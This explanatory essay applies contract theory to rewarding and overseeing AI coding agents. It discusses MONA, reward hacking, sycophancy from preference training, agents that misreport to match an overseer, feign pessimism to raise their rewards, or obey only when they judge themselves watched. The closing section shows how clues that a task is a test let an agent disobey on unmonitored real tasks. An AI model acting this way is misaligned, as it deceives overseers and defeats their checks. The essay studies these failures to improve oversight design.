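Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on actual results in the loan task. They let a frozen copy of the agent finish each case and used its result as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and the hack returned.

The MONA researchers rank six ways of forming approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally, which rules out any rewrite the overseer couldn't complete. In the second, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Riskier options use prediction markets, then simulations. In the riskiest, the overseer waits for the real result, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

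Supplying this much approval takes work, so developers will want to automate it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to predict whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belongs to the hack, then rewards the agent with the first prediction minus the second. This requires labelled examples of the hack, and part of MONA's original appeal was that it did not need them.

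#### What MONA costs

The main drawback of rewarding the overseer's assessment is that it loses good ideas that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first considered a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising winning move is a good move, whereas a surprising repair that passes its tests may be good or may only get round the tests.

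MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. An agent still gains by making its overseer think an action will turn out well, and the researchers list sycophancy among the problems MONA can't fix. In January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because the possible harm was limited and monitoring would catch most problems. They gave that advice before the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

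### Yes men

An agent rewarded according to the overseer's opinion has a reason to study that opinion instead of the software. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that when a firm evaluates workers subjectively, the same reward that motivates them to work also gives them a reason to agree with their supervisors.

The blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants to estimate a number, and a worker can investigate it, with the accuracy of his estimate improving the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only base the worker's pay on how close his report is to her estimate.

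Suppose the number is how many days a rewrite will take. The coding agent investigates and estimates 10 days, with a typical error of 2. The overseer's own estimate has a typical error of 4. The agent infers from the overseer's remarks that this estimate is about 16 days, give or take 2. The agent weights the sources by their precision, as before, and allows for the remarks being only an indirect guide to the truth. Its best estimate of the time the rewrite will take is then 11 days, but its best guess at the overseer's estimate is 15, so it reports 15.

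The overseer can't correct for this, because she doesn't know how much the agent learned from her remarks. A report of 15 might come from an agent that found 15 or from one that found 10 and adjusted its report based on her remarks. If the agent knew her estimate exactly, it would report 16 and have no reason to investigate. If it knew nothing about her estimate, it would report 10, which is what she wanted to find out.

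Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, and that conformity is likely to shift decisions to the boss. His argument is compatible with Van den Steen's because the agent in Van den Steen's model has no private information, so an overseer who rewards it for agreeing loses no information. In the earlier case, where the agent had seen a log that the overseer hadn't, the overseer would lose the information in the log.

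The example also suggests a partial remedy, which is to get the agent's report before the agent can learn the overseer's view. This doesn't help if the overseer has already given an order, or if a language model's user states their opinion in the question, as users often do.

### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

Sycophancy in language models looks like the same behaviour. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined human comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

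Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such comparisons makes sycophancy worse. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Under weak training pressure, sycophancy rises if the reward model scores the agreeing responses higher on average. Strong pressure can change the result, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores may then outweigh the rest. The effect is small for a model that almost always gives one kind of response, since training has little of the other kind to reinforce.

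Most raters can prefer agreement without the reward favouring it on average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. Raters choose agreement in most comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so a reward model that fits these preferences exactly would favour correction on average.

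Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most of them. They then drew several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is good causal evidence about how selection by a reward model affects sycophancy.

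Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that raters may also prefer it because they sometimes share the user's mistake, especially when they wrote the prompt themselves. If this is right, some sycophancy occurs because an assessment reward is working as Van den Steen describes and the overseer is wrong.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. Applying the penalty requires knowing when the user is wrong, and a developer who knows that has less need for the raters' opinions.

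#### Which stage of training is responsible

Developers usually take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy in the open model OLMo-3 emerged in the preference stage. That stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other. Six other methods that learn from good and bad examples produced at least as much sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference, although the same filtering worked well on other behaviours. A model can therefore learn sycophancy from preference data even when no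 one can identify the examples that reward it.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to released ones, on multiple-choice questions. They found that sycophancy consisted of two behaviours with different origins.

Every base model already deferred to claims that appeared in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons between kinds of claim, on four sets of questions, base models and their released versions gave more weight to the same kind of claim in 196 of 200 cases, so preference training can't have created this ranking.

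The other behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave them up more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. This increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The preference stage reduced the behaviour in one family, Tülu 3, but in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage.

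Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its preference by more than its original answer's lead. Later training made those leads two to twenty times as large, so the released models changed fewer answers when the claim was in the question, even though the claim shifted their preferences at least as much in most model families. When the same claim came as a reply to the model's answer, the released models adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when it was part of the question.

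Most of these models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems. Still, they show that a model can be sycophantic without ever being rewarded for agreeing, since supervised fine-tuning only trains it to imitate. Preference training amplifies sycophancy under conditions that researchers can now measure, and correcting the reward won't remove the sycophancy a model learned before that stage.

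### What disagreement is good for

Agreement with the decision maker also gives an adviser less reason to look for evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser and a decision maker who want the same result but have different priors. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and can then show or hide what turns up but can't fake it.

Suppose the overseer must decide how many days to schedule for a repair, and its loss is the square of the error in days. The overseer expects the repair to take 10 days and the coding agent expects 12, each with a typical error of 1 day. A trial would measure the time, also with a typical error of 1 day. Without a trial, the overseer will schedule 10 days, and the agent expects a loss of 5. If the overseer sees a trial result, it will schedule the midpoint between 10 and that result, and the agent expects a loss of 1.5.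 The trial is therefore worth 3.5 to the agent, but would be worth only 0.5 if the agent also expected 10 days.

The disagreeing agent works harder because it expects the evidence to persuade the overseer, but it also hides more results. If the trial gives 9 days, the agent revises its estimate to 10.5 and would rather the overseer's estimate stay at 10 than fall to 9.5. An overseer who understands this takes silence as suggesting an unfavourable result and schedules less than 10 days, which gives the agent a second reason to find a result it can show.

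Che and Kartik prove that the decision maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least a little. An adviser who disagrees only slightly hides almost nothing, and the adviser's extra effort is worth more than the information lost. A small difference in goals doesn't necessarily help, because an adviser who merely wants a different decision has no reason to expect the evidence to favour it.

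The benefit depends on the overseer keeping the right to decide. If the agent sets the schedule itself, it has nobody to persuade, and the value of the trial falls from 3.5 to 0.5. *The Limits of Authority* (Van den Steen, 2007) finds that letting agents decide makes them work harder, but its agent works on carrying out the decision, while Che and Kartik's adviser looks for evidence beforehand. An agent that gives the rewrite an 80% chance of success and the patch 20% has four times as much reason to put effort into the rewrite, if effort is useful only when the project succeeds. If effort instead makes up for a bad decision, letting the agent decide reduces its effort. Delegation also makes it harder to coordinate people who disagree.

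An overseer who wants the agent to implement the patch and work hard on it can try to persuade it that the patch is right. If new evidence raised the agent's confidence in the patch from 20% to 40%, the agent would have twice as much reason to work on it. Van den Steen accordingly finds that managers should rely more on persuasion when effort matters more. But new evidence could also lower the agent's confidence, and an agent that would have obeyed before may then refuse.

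Rewarding only the overseer's assessment removes the agent's motive to look for evidence and can even give it a motive to avoid evidence. Suppose the coding agent's reward is the probability of success the overseer assigns to the repair it chooses. It can apply the patch now and earn 0.9, or run the diagnostic first. Seeing the error pattern would raise the overseer's confidence in the patch to 96%, and not seeing it would lower it to 82%. Because the agent thinks the overseer is wrong, it gives the pattern only a 28% chance of appearing. It therefore expects to earn about 0.86 if it runs the diagnostic, so it does better by skipping it.

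### Subjective evaluation and overconfident workers

Coding agents also judge their own work, usually too favourably. In *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers*, Foschi and Santos-Pinto (2021) ask how a firm should pay a worker who overrates their own work when nobody can measure the result. In their model, the firm and the worker each form a private opinion of the work, and the firm's is better informed. If the worker is rational, the best contract bases pay on the firm's opinion alone.

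One kind of overconfident worker overestimates the chance of success, which can strengthen or weaken his incentive to work hard. Suppose hard work actually raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. A worker who thinks it raises the chance from 40% to 90% will work hard for a smaller bonus, while one who thinks it raises the chance from 60% to 80% needs a larger bonus, because he expects to do well even without working hard. The worker also overvalues the contract, since he expects the firm to approve of his work more often than it will. The firm can use this to pay him less. Foschi and Santos-Pinto find that overestimation never makes both sides better off.

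Another kind of worker overrates the accuracy of his opinion of his own work, so he expects the firm to agree with him more often than it does. If the two opinions match 70% of the time and he expects 90%, then when the firm promises 10 points for a match, he expects to receive 9 on average and the firm expects to pay 7. When this bias is large enough, the firm does best to base pay on both its own assessment and the worker's. Moderate overconfidence can benefit both sides because it reduces the waste that such contracts need to keep everyone honest, but severe overconfidence lets the firm exploit the worker.

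The firm in this model knows exactly how biased the worker is, while a developer can estimate an agent's bias from past forecasts. A trained agent doesn't choose whether to accept a contract, so the results about exploitation have no clear counterpart in training. The point about incentives does apply to an agent that plans. If it thinks its first draft will probably pass, a bonus for approval gives it little reason to check the draft.

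### Choosing between the two

If the overseer can verify results and the same kind of dispute keeps coming up, rewarding results works at least as well as rewarding the overseer's assessment, whoever is right. Suppose the agent is right in 80% of disputes. Training on results will eventually produce the right repair 80% of the time, and training on the overseer's assessment 20%. If the agent is right in only 20%, both reach 80%, because failed rewrites teach the agent to follow orders. The relative accuracy of their beliefs matters most in situations that training didn't cover, where rewarding the assessment helps if the overseer knows more than the agent and does harm if the agent knows more.

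Imperfect checks can reverse this advantage. Suppose rewrites work in 40% of disputes and patches in 60%, and the tests catch every broken patch but only half the broken rewrites. Rewrites then pass 70% of the time and patches 60%. Rewarding the agent for passing those tests teaches it to rewrite, even though an overseer who trusted patches would get more working software. The case for rewarding the overseer's assessment is strongest when the agent can influence the check, as in the experiment where it wrote its own tests.

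The harm a wrong act would do matters because an agent trained on outcome rewards learns from failures that have actually happened. An overseer can tolerate a hundred failed rewrites of a web page but not one failure that destroys customers' records. If it rewards its own assessment instead, it can judge a proposal before anyone carries it out. Testing actions on a copy of the system is a safe way to get results, though Farquhar and colleagues' ranking suggests that rewarding simulated results brings back some of the hacks.

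For the faulty module, the overseer could ask for the agent's estimate before giving its own, reward the agent for repairs that work on a copy, and use its approval only to decide which repair goes live. The agent would then have a reason to find the log that proves the overseer wrong, and the overseer would still see that log before anything irreversible happened.

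## Setting rewards and penalties for an agent with a wrong picture of the world

A reward for working software motivates an agent to be careful only if the agent thinks care makes the software more likely to work. To choose the size of the reward, the overseer therefore has to know how much difference the agent thinks care makes.

Suppose the coding agent and its overseer now agree on the patch, and the agent can apply it quickly or carefully. Working carefully lowers the agent's utility by 0.2 but raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. If the overseer gives a reward of s for success, careful work raises the agent's expected reward by 0.4s, so a reward of 0.5 is just enough to offset the lost utility. An agent with a different estimate of how much care improves the chance of success needs a different reward.

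| What the agent thinks careful work does | Payment needed | What the overseer pays on average |
|---|---|---|
| Raises success from 40% to 80% (correct) | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Raises success from 40% to 90% | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Raises success from 40% to 50% | 2 | 1.60 |

The last column uses the true 80% in every row, because the overseer pays for actual successes. If a success is worth 2 to the overseer, careful work by the accurate agent leaves the overseer 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, compared with 0.8 from unpaid quick work. Careful work by the pessimistic agent leaves the overseer nothing, so the overseer does better by accepting quick work. Evidence that corrected the agent's pessimism would be worth 0.4 per repair to the overseer.

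In general, the reward must be at least the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success that the agent expects from it. For a given increase, the agent's estimate of its chances without effort doesn't matter. A coding agent that overrates its finished patches may therefore need either a larger or a smaller reward, as with Foschi and Santos-Pinto's overconfident workers. To find out which, an overseer could ask the agent to forecast its chance of success with and without an extra round of testing. *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (Sinander, 2023) defines optimism and overconfidence by how people choose between contracts, and shows that these choices reveal the parameters of the standard model of effort and pay.

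All this concerns an agent that knows the terms and plans around them, and not a reward that serves only as a training signal.

### When a reward becomes a bet

Two parties who disagree about the chance of success can both expect to gain from a wager on it. Suppose the agent thinks its careful patch has a 90% chance of working and the overseer thinks 80%. They add a clause to their contract under which the overseer pays 1 more if the patch works and the agent gives up 6 if it fails. The agent expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 from the clause, and the overseer expects to gain 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. The clause does not improve the software, and if the overseer is right, the agent loses an average of 0.4 to the overseer.

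Making the clause ten times larger multiplies both expected gains by ten. If neither party minds risk, no size is best, and a model that allowed clauses of any size would have no solution. Economists therefore limit the bet, for example by keeping the agent's share of a success between 0 and 1, as in the obedience condition, or by ruling out negative payments.

Aversion to risk also limits it. Adrian and Westerfield (2006), in *Disagreement and Learning in a Dynamic Contracting Model*, assume that each party has a constant degree of risk aversion, A for the principal and a for the agent. When the principal can dictate effort, the best contract adds a term to the agent's pay that has nothing to do with effort:

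ln(agent's probability of what happened / principal's probability of it) / (A + a)

For the patch, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 if it works and 0.1/0.2 if it fails. If A + a is 1, the agent receives 0.12 more for a success and 0.69 less for a failure. If A + a is 0.1, the figures are 1.2 and 6.9, and they grow without limit as both parties become indifferent to risk. The bet also means that the standard remedy, selling the firm to the agent, is no longer the best contract. Adrian and Westerfield point out that a full sale leaves the two sides no way to bet on their disagreement, so both would expect to gain from a different contract.

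Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *Speculative Contracts*, go further and propose treating contracts that depend on the worker's actions as bets rather than as tools for getting effort. An employer offers a menu of these contracts to sort workers by what they believe. An overseer could do the same with the coding agent by letting it choose between a reward of 0.4 for certain and a reward of 0.5 only if it succeeds. A risk-neutral agent takes the second only if it thinks success is more than 80% likely.

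An overconfident agent can need a smaller reward for the same effort, yet want a larger one as a bet on its own success. *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard* (de la Rosa, 2007 working paper; journal version 2011) shows that the stronger effect depends on how overconfident the agent is. In its model, the principal and the agent know that they disagree, and only the agent dislikes risk. If the agent is slightly overconfident, the principal offers just enough incentive to get the effort, and that amount falls as the agent believes its effort will achieve more. Beyond a certain level of overconfidence, the betting effect is stronger, and the principal offers more incentive than the effort requires.

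The turning point is easy to find if the agent's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its pay. Careful work again costs 0.2, now measured in units of satisfaction, and actually succeeds 80% of the time. The agent thinks quick work succeeds 40% of the time and careful work succeeds with probability p. It will work carefully only if the pay for success is at least exp(0.2/(p − 0.4)) times the pay for failure. If the contract were purely a bet on the outcome, this ratio would be the agent's odds of success divided by the principal's odds of 4 to 1. The contract uses the larger of the two ratios.

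| Agent's estimate p | Ratio needed for effort | Ratio wanted as a bet | Ratio in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 84% | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 1.49 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 1.44 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

Incentives weaken until p reaches about 86% and then strengthen quickly. De la Rosa finds that when several principals compete for an agent, slight overconfidence about effort can benefit the agent by reducing the risk it bears. If there is only one principal, the principal keeps the gain. In either case, a severely overconfident agent bears too much risk.

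De la Rosa suggests that the theory explains why some small bonuses work surprisingly well. In 1995, Continental Airlines promised every hourly employee $65 for each month in which it ranked among the industry's top five for punctuality, and its punctuality improved notably. Employees who overrated their own influence on punctuality would respond even to a bonus that small. But Knez and Simester, who studied the case, thought the main reason was that employees monitored one another, and we can't tell from the airline's results alone which explanation is right.

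The betting effect could matter for AI systems if an overseer let agents compete for tasks by staking points on their success. De la Rosa shows that a principal choosing among equally able agents prefers the most overconfident one, because that agent accepts the worst terms. An auction for software repairs would also favour overconfident agents. If those agents are also less able, the overseer collects more forfeited points but gets worse software.

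### Why experience may not correct the agent

More results are enough to correct a pessimistic agent if it considers the truth possible, but they may not be enough for an agent with misspecified beliefs, because the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explain what happens to a Bayesian agent in that position. Its beliefs usually settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that keeps a language model near its starting policy in training. For a coin whose true chance of heads is θ*, the divergence of a hypothesis θ is

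KL(θ*‖θ) = θ* ln(θ*/θ) + (1 − θ*) ln((1 − θ*)/(1 − θ))

The divergence of θ is the average amount, per flip, by which θ predicts worse than the truth does. In one example, the coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible chances of heads. The divergence is 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, the next best. If 100 flips produce 50 heads, an agent that started with even odds between those two values will favour 0.6 by about 800 to 1. More flips make it more confident in 0.6, even though that value is false.

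The agent's beliefs may also never settle. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as a coin's probability of heads, and the coin is fair, both values fit equally well. Its confidence then keeps swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other, whatever its prior.

A coin lands the same way whatever anyone believes about it, but an agent that chooses its actions also chooses which results it sees. To describe where such an agent ends up, Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, introduced the equilibrium in the paper's title. It has two conditions:

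- Each action the agent takes is the best one under its belief.
- Its belief fits the results of those actions at least as well as any other belief it considers possible.

Suppose the coding agent considers two theories of its own work, both wrong.

| | Success after quick work | Success after careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40% | 80% |
| Theory A | 20% | 70% |
| Theory B | 50% | 60% |

The overseer gives a reward of 0.5 for each success, which is enough to make an agent that knows the truth work carefully. An agent that believes theory A expects care to raise its success rate by 50 percentage points, so it works carefully and succeeds 80% of the time. That rate fits theory A better than theory B (a divergence of 0.026 against 0.092), so the agent keeps believing theory A. An agent that believes theory B expects care to add only 10 points, so it works quickly and succeeds 40% of the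 time. That rate fits theory B better (a divergence of 0.020 against 0.105 for theory A), so this agent keeps its belief too. Either pattern can last forever under the same reward, depending on the agent's starting beliefs.

An agent stuck in the quick pattern has seen the evidence against its view. It expects quick work to succeed half the time and sees it succeed 40% of the time, but it keeps its view because the only other view it considers fits the evidence even worse. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish this from the older idea of a self-confirming equilibrium, in which an agent's only mistakes are about what it hasn't tried.

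The overseer can break the pattern by temporarily paying 2, which makes careful work worthwhile even under theory B. If the agent starts at 9 to 1 in favour of theory B, it needs about 50 careful repairs on average before a payment of 0.5 is enough to keep it working carefully. The temporary payment costs the overseer up to 1.2 more per repair than the permanent one. Showing the agent a trustworthy record of another agent's careful repairs would have the same effect at a lower cost.

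Such long-run results describe a system that keeps learning from its own work, through stored notes or repeated training.

### How much a small error can cost

Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, ask whether a learning agent reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and what contract the principal should offer if it does. Their agent updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action it thinks best for the current period. With two actions and no coincidental ties between its beliefs, the share of time it spends on each action converges to such an equilibrium. With three or more actions it may not, and the paper constructs an example that never settles. Finding even an approximate equilibrium can then take an impractical amount of computation, if a standard conjecture about computational hardness holds. An overseer who can't predict what an agent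 will end up doing can't easily choose the best reward for it.

The best contract can be computed when the agent has two actions, but Li and Oikonomou show that an error of almost any size can make it much worse. In their example, a job can produce a value of 0, 1 or 2. Good work costs the agent 0.6 and produces 1 with probability 0.86 and 2 with a tiny probability, say 0.001. Bad work costs nothing, produces 1 with probability 0.14, and never produces 2.

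If the agent knows all this, the principal can promise 600 for a value of 2 and nothing otherwise. Good work then earns the agent 0.6 on average, which just covers its cost, and the principal keeps about 0.86 − 0.6 = 0.26.

If the agent's only mistake is thinking that bad work has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a value of 2, the prize of 600 no longer gives it any reason to work well. The principal has to pay for a value of 1 instead, which the agent thinks good work makes 72 percentage points more likely. The payment must be 0.6/0.72 = 0.83, and the principal pays it 86% of the time, which leaves the principal about 0.14. The mistake cuts the principal's return by a factor of about 1.81, and that factor doesn't fall as the rare chance, and with it the agent's error, shrinks towards zero.

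The example relies on an enormous prize for a very rare result. If no payment could exceed 2, the prize would give even the accurate agent almost no incentive, and the principal would get about 0.14 from either agent. The theorem is therefore a warning about contracts that depend on rare events, not evidence that small errors usually do this much harm. AI developers could create the same weakness by giving an agent a huge bonus for something that almost never happens.

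### Working out what the agent believes

Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, study an overseer who knows how the environment works and pays an agent that doesn't know this. At each step of the task, the agent takes an action a in state s at a cost c(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′. The overseer promises a payment b(s, s′) for each possible transition from s to s′.

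For each action it might want, the overseer finds the cheapest payments that make the agent choose it. At the last step, this means choosing payments of zero or more to minimise

Σ μ_P(s′ | s, a) b(s, s′)

subject to the condition that, for every other action a′,

Σ μ_A(s′ | s, a) b(s, s′) − c(s, a) ≥ Σ μ_A(s′ | s, a′) b(s, s′) − c(s, a′)

The sums run over the possible new states, where μ_P gives their true probabilities and μ_A gives the probabilities the agent assigns to them. The payments enter only as sums with fixed weights, so this is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Working backwards from the last step, the overseer solves it for every action and picks the action that leaves the most after payment. At earlier steps, both sides of the condition also include what the agent expects to earn later, according to its own model. The payment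 of 0.5 for a careful patch is the solution when there is one step and the only results are success and failure.

The overseer minimises the expected payment under the true probabilities, subject to a condition that uses the agent's probabilities. The solution therefore rewards results that the agent thinks its work makes likely but that seldom occur. Suppose an outside reviewer praises 5% of patches at random, and the agent thinks careful work raises the chance of praise from zero to 30%. Promising the agent 0.67 for praise is enough to make it work carefully. An agent with accurate beliefs needs only 0.5 for a success, but that reward costs the overseer an average of 0.4 per patch, compared with 0.033 for the reward tied to praise. Careful work costs the agent 0.2, so it loses about 0.17 per patch on average. De la Rosa mentions in passing that a principal can save money by paying on a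 signal she herself considers uninformative, if the agent thinks it reflects effort.

In simulations, Yılmaz and colleagues found that the overseer promised more to an agent with a wrong model than to one with the right model, but paid less in practice and ended up better off. The agent with the wrong model received less than it expected. The results were averaged over 20 trials in random environments with five states, three actions and three steps, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 and payments of at most 2.

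Li and Oikonomou's principal loses from the agent's mistake, whereas the overseer in the random environments gains. In those environments the agent makes many mistakes in different directions, and the overseer can tie payment to whichever result the agent most overrates. Li and Oikonomou built their case so that a single mistake removes the only cheap payment. Whether a real overseer gains or loses depends on which errors the agent makes and on how many different results the overseer can reward.

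To use such contracts, the overseer has to know μ_A. It can infer μ_A from the agent's choices, but not from the changes of state, which follow the true probabilities. Whether the coding agent works carefully when offered 0.45 shows whether it thinks care adds at least 44 percentage points to the chance of success. Yılmaz and colleagues automated this inference. Their overseer starts with 300 candidate models of the agent, which it treats as equally likely. In each of 200 rounds, it draws a model at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and offers the contract that would be best if that model were correct. It then observes what the agent does and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the models that predicted those actions.

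When each round had three steps and the candidates included the agent's model, the overseer's beliefs converged on it. With one step per round, they sometimes didn't, because the agent rarely or never visited some states and several models predicted the same behaviour. When the researchers removed the agent's model from the list, so that the overseer's beliefs about the agent were also misspecified, the overseer did not settle on a single substitute. This happened even though the closest candidate had a divergence of only 0.002 from the agent's model, compared with 0.36 between the agent's model and the truth. Candidates closer to the agent's model generally gave better results, but small differences in probabilities could noticeably change the payments and the overseer's losses, and the divergence poorly predicted which errors mattered.

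The researchers scored the overseer by the absolute difference between its return and the return it would get if it knew the agent's model. A wrong guess about the model can occasionally earn the overseer more, so a low score indicates accuracy but not always a higher return.

The method also relies on the strong assumptions that the overseer knows what each action costs the agent and that the agent wants only the payments. Without them, the overseer can't separate what the agent believes from what it values by looking at its choices alone. The method further assumes that the agent takes each offer at face value. An agent that understood why the offers kept changing could gain by acting pessimistic. If it thinks care raises its chance of success to 90%, it expects a net 0.16 from careful work at a payment of 0.4. It could raise that to 1.6 by working quickly until the overseer offers 2. A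 language model that reads about how its overseer sets rewards might work this out.

### When the agent learns better

A reward that relies on an agent's mistaken belief works only while the agent holds that belief. After 20 careful patches, the agent that hoped for praise expects about six compliments but will typically have received one. If it considers it possible that care has no effect on praise, it will soon conclude that this is true, and the bonus will stop working. The overseer then has to reward success instead and bear the full 0.4.

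Until then the overseer saves about 0.37 on each patch, which gives it a reason to keep the agent from seeing the reviewer's record. But an agent that misunderstands what reviewers respond to also makes worse decisions about which faults to fix, and those decisions leave the overseer worse off. Yılmaz and colleagues' agent keeps the same model throughout, so their results don't include either effect.

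Learning helps the overseer when the agent starts out pessimistic. Once the agent discovers that care adds 40 points rather than 10, the reward can fall from 2 to 0.5. An overseer who doesn't notice will keep offering four times the necessary reward, and will also need a penalty four times as high to make the agent obey an order it thinks is mistaken.

Adrian and Westerfield study a contract in which both sides keep learning and each knows how the other's beliefs will change. The value of betting on the project rises and falls with the disagreement, which adds a risk that the principal has to account for. The part of the agent's pay that varies with results is moderate and shrinks over time when the disagreement is moderate, but is large and grows when the disagreement is large. A small early shock to beliefs can switch the contract from one pattern to the other, and the difference in pay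 can persist even after the two sides agree.

An AI agent's beliefs can also change all at once when a developer replaces one version of the model with the next. An overseer who has tuned rewards to the old version's errors has little reason to expect those rewards to suit the new one.

### Giving an agent a different reward from the designer's aim

Points cost a developer no money, unlike an employer's payments, so the developer can promise the pessimistic agent 2 points for a success and consider only whether the agent then behaves well.

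In 2010 the computer scientists Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis studied this question as the optimal reward problem. The designer scores what happens with a function U and gives the agent a reward function R, which may differ from U. The agent pursues R as well as it can, and the designer looks for the R that leads this particular agent to the highest expected U. No reward does better than R = U for an agent that plans perfectly with a correct model, but a different reward may do better if the agent is limited.

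Suppose the designer counts a success as 1 and subtracts 0.2 for careful work, so that careful work scores 0.6 on average and quick work 0.4. If the pessimistic agent receives this reward, it expects 0.3 from careful work and 0.4 from quick work, so it works quickly. If the designer more than doubles the points for success, the larger reward offsets the agent's underestimate. The agent then works carefully, and the designer's own score rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

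The agent may also be limited in how far ahead it plans. If a repair takes three steps and only the last one earns a reward, an agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to prefer any first step. A reward of 0.1 for each completed step can lead it to finish the repair. But an agent that looks further ahead may notice that it can undo a step and complete it again for another 0.1, and may never finish. A reward that makes up for one agent's weakness can therefore mislead a more capable agent.

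Doubling the points for success also strengthens the agent's incentive to disobey an order it thinks is mistaken. The designer could instead leave success at 1 and add 0.1 for running the full set of tests, which is just enough to make the pessimistic agent work carefully. This bonus doesn't strengthen the incentive to disobey, but it rewards testing itself, so the agent may run useless tests or ignore the results.

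### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

Penalties work through the agent's beliefs too. In the obedience condition, the agent was sure to pay the penalty if it disobeyed. Suppose instead that the overseer detects disobedience only some of the time, and then imposes a fine F. If d is the chance of detection that the agent believes in, and it has no intrinsic motivation, it obeys when

d × F ≥ α(2ν − 1)

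With a full share of success (α = 1), 80% confidence in the rewrite (ν = 0.8) and a fine of 2, the right side is 0.6. The agent therefore obeys if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 30%.

The agent's decision depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, whatever the true chance. If the overseer catches half of all forbidden rewrites but the agent thinks it catches a fifth, the agent will rewrite the module and be penalized half the time. The overseer's checks are frequent enough to deter the agent if it knew the true rate. An overseer who checks often should therefore tell the agent and support the claim with records.

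An overseer that rarely checks an agent's work might claim to check it often. This works if the agent believes the claim, but an agent that keeps track of how often it is checked will find out, and may then be less likely to believe other things the overseer tells it. A model with no memory between tasks can't find out that way, though its training data may include accounts of how developers really monitor their systems.

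#### Agents that can recognise a test

Overseers often check an agent by giving it test tasks, but developers and outside evaluators have found that recent language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Some models mention in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Models can also mistake a test for ordinary use or ordinary use for a test, and they may suspect a test without writing it down, so it is hard to measure how often the suspicion changes what they do.

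Suppose half of the coding agent's tasks are tests, in which the overseer catches every forbidden rewrite, and the rest are real tasks that nobody checks. An agent that can't tell them apart puts the chance of detection at 50% and always obeys. Now suppose that 90% of the tests and 10% of the real tasks contain suspiciously tidy files, and the agent knows this. When it sees tidy files, it puts the chance of detection at 90% and obeys. Otherwise it puts the chance at 10% and rewrites the module. The overseer sees the agent obey in 90% of tests and doesn't see that it disobeys in 90% of real tasks.

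A weaker clue might do no harm. If tidy files appeared in 60% of tests and 40% of real tasks, an agent that didn't see them would put the chance of detection at 40%, still above the 30% needed for it to obey. A larger fine also helps. With a fine of 6, the agent obeys even when it thinks the chance of detection is only 10%. But a larger fine does more damage when the overseer punishes an obedient agent by mistake, and it gives a disobedient agent more reason to hide what it has done.

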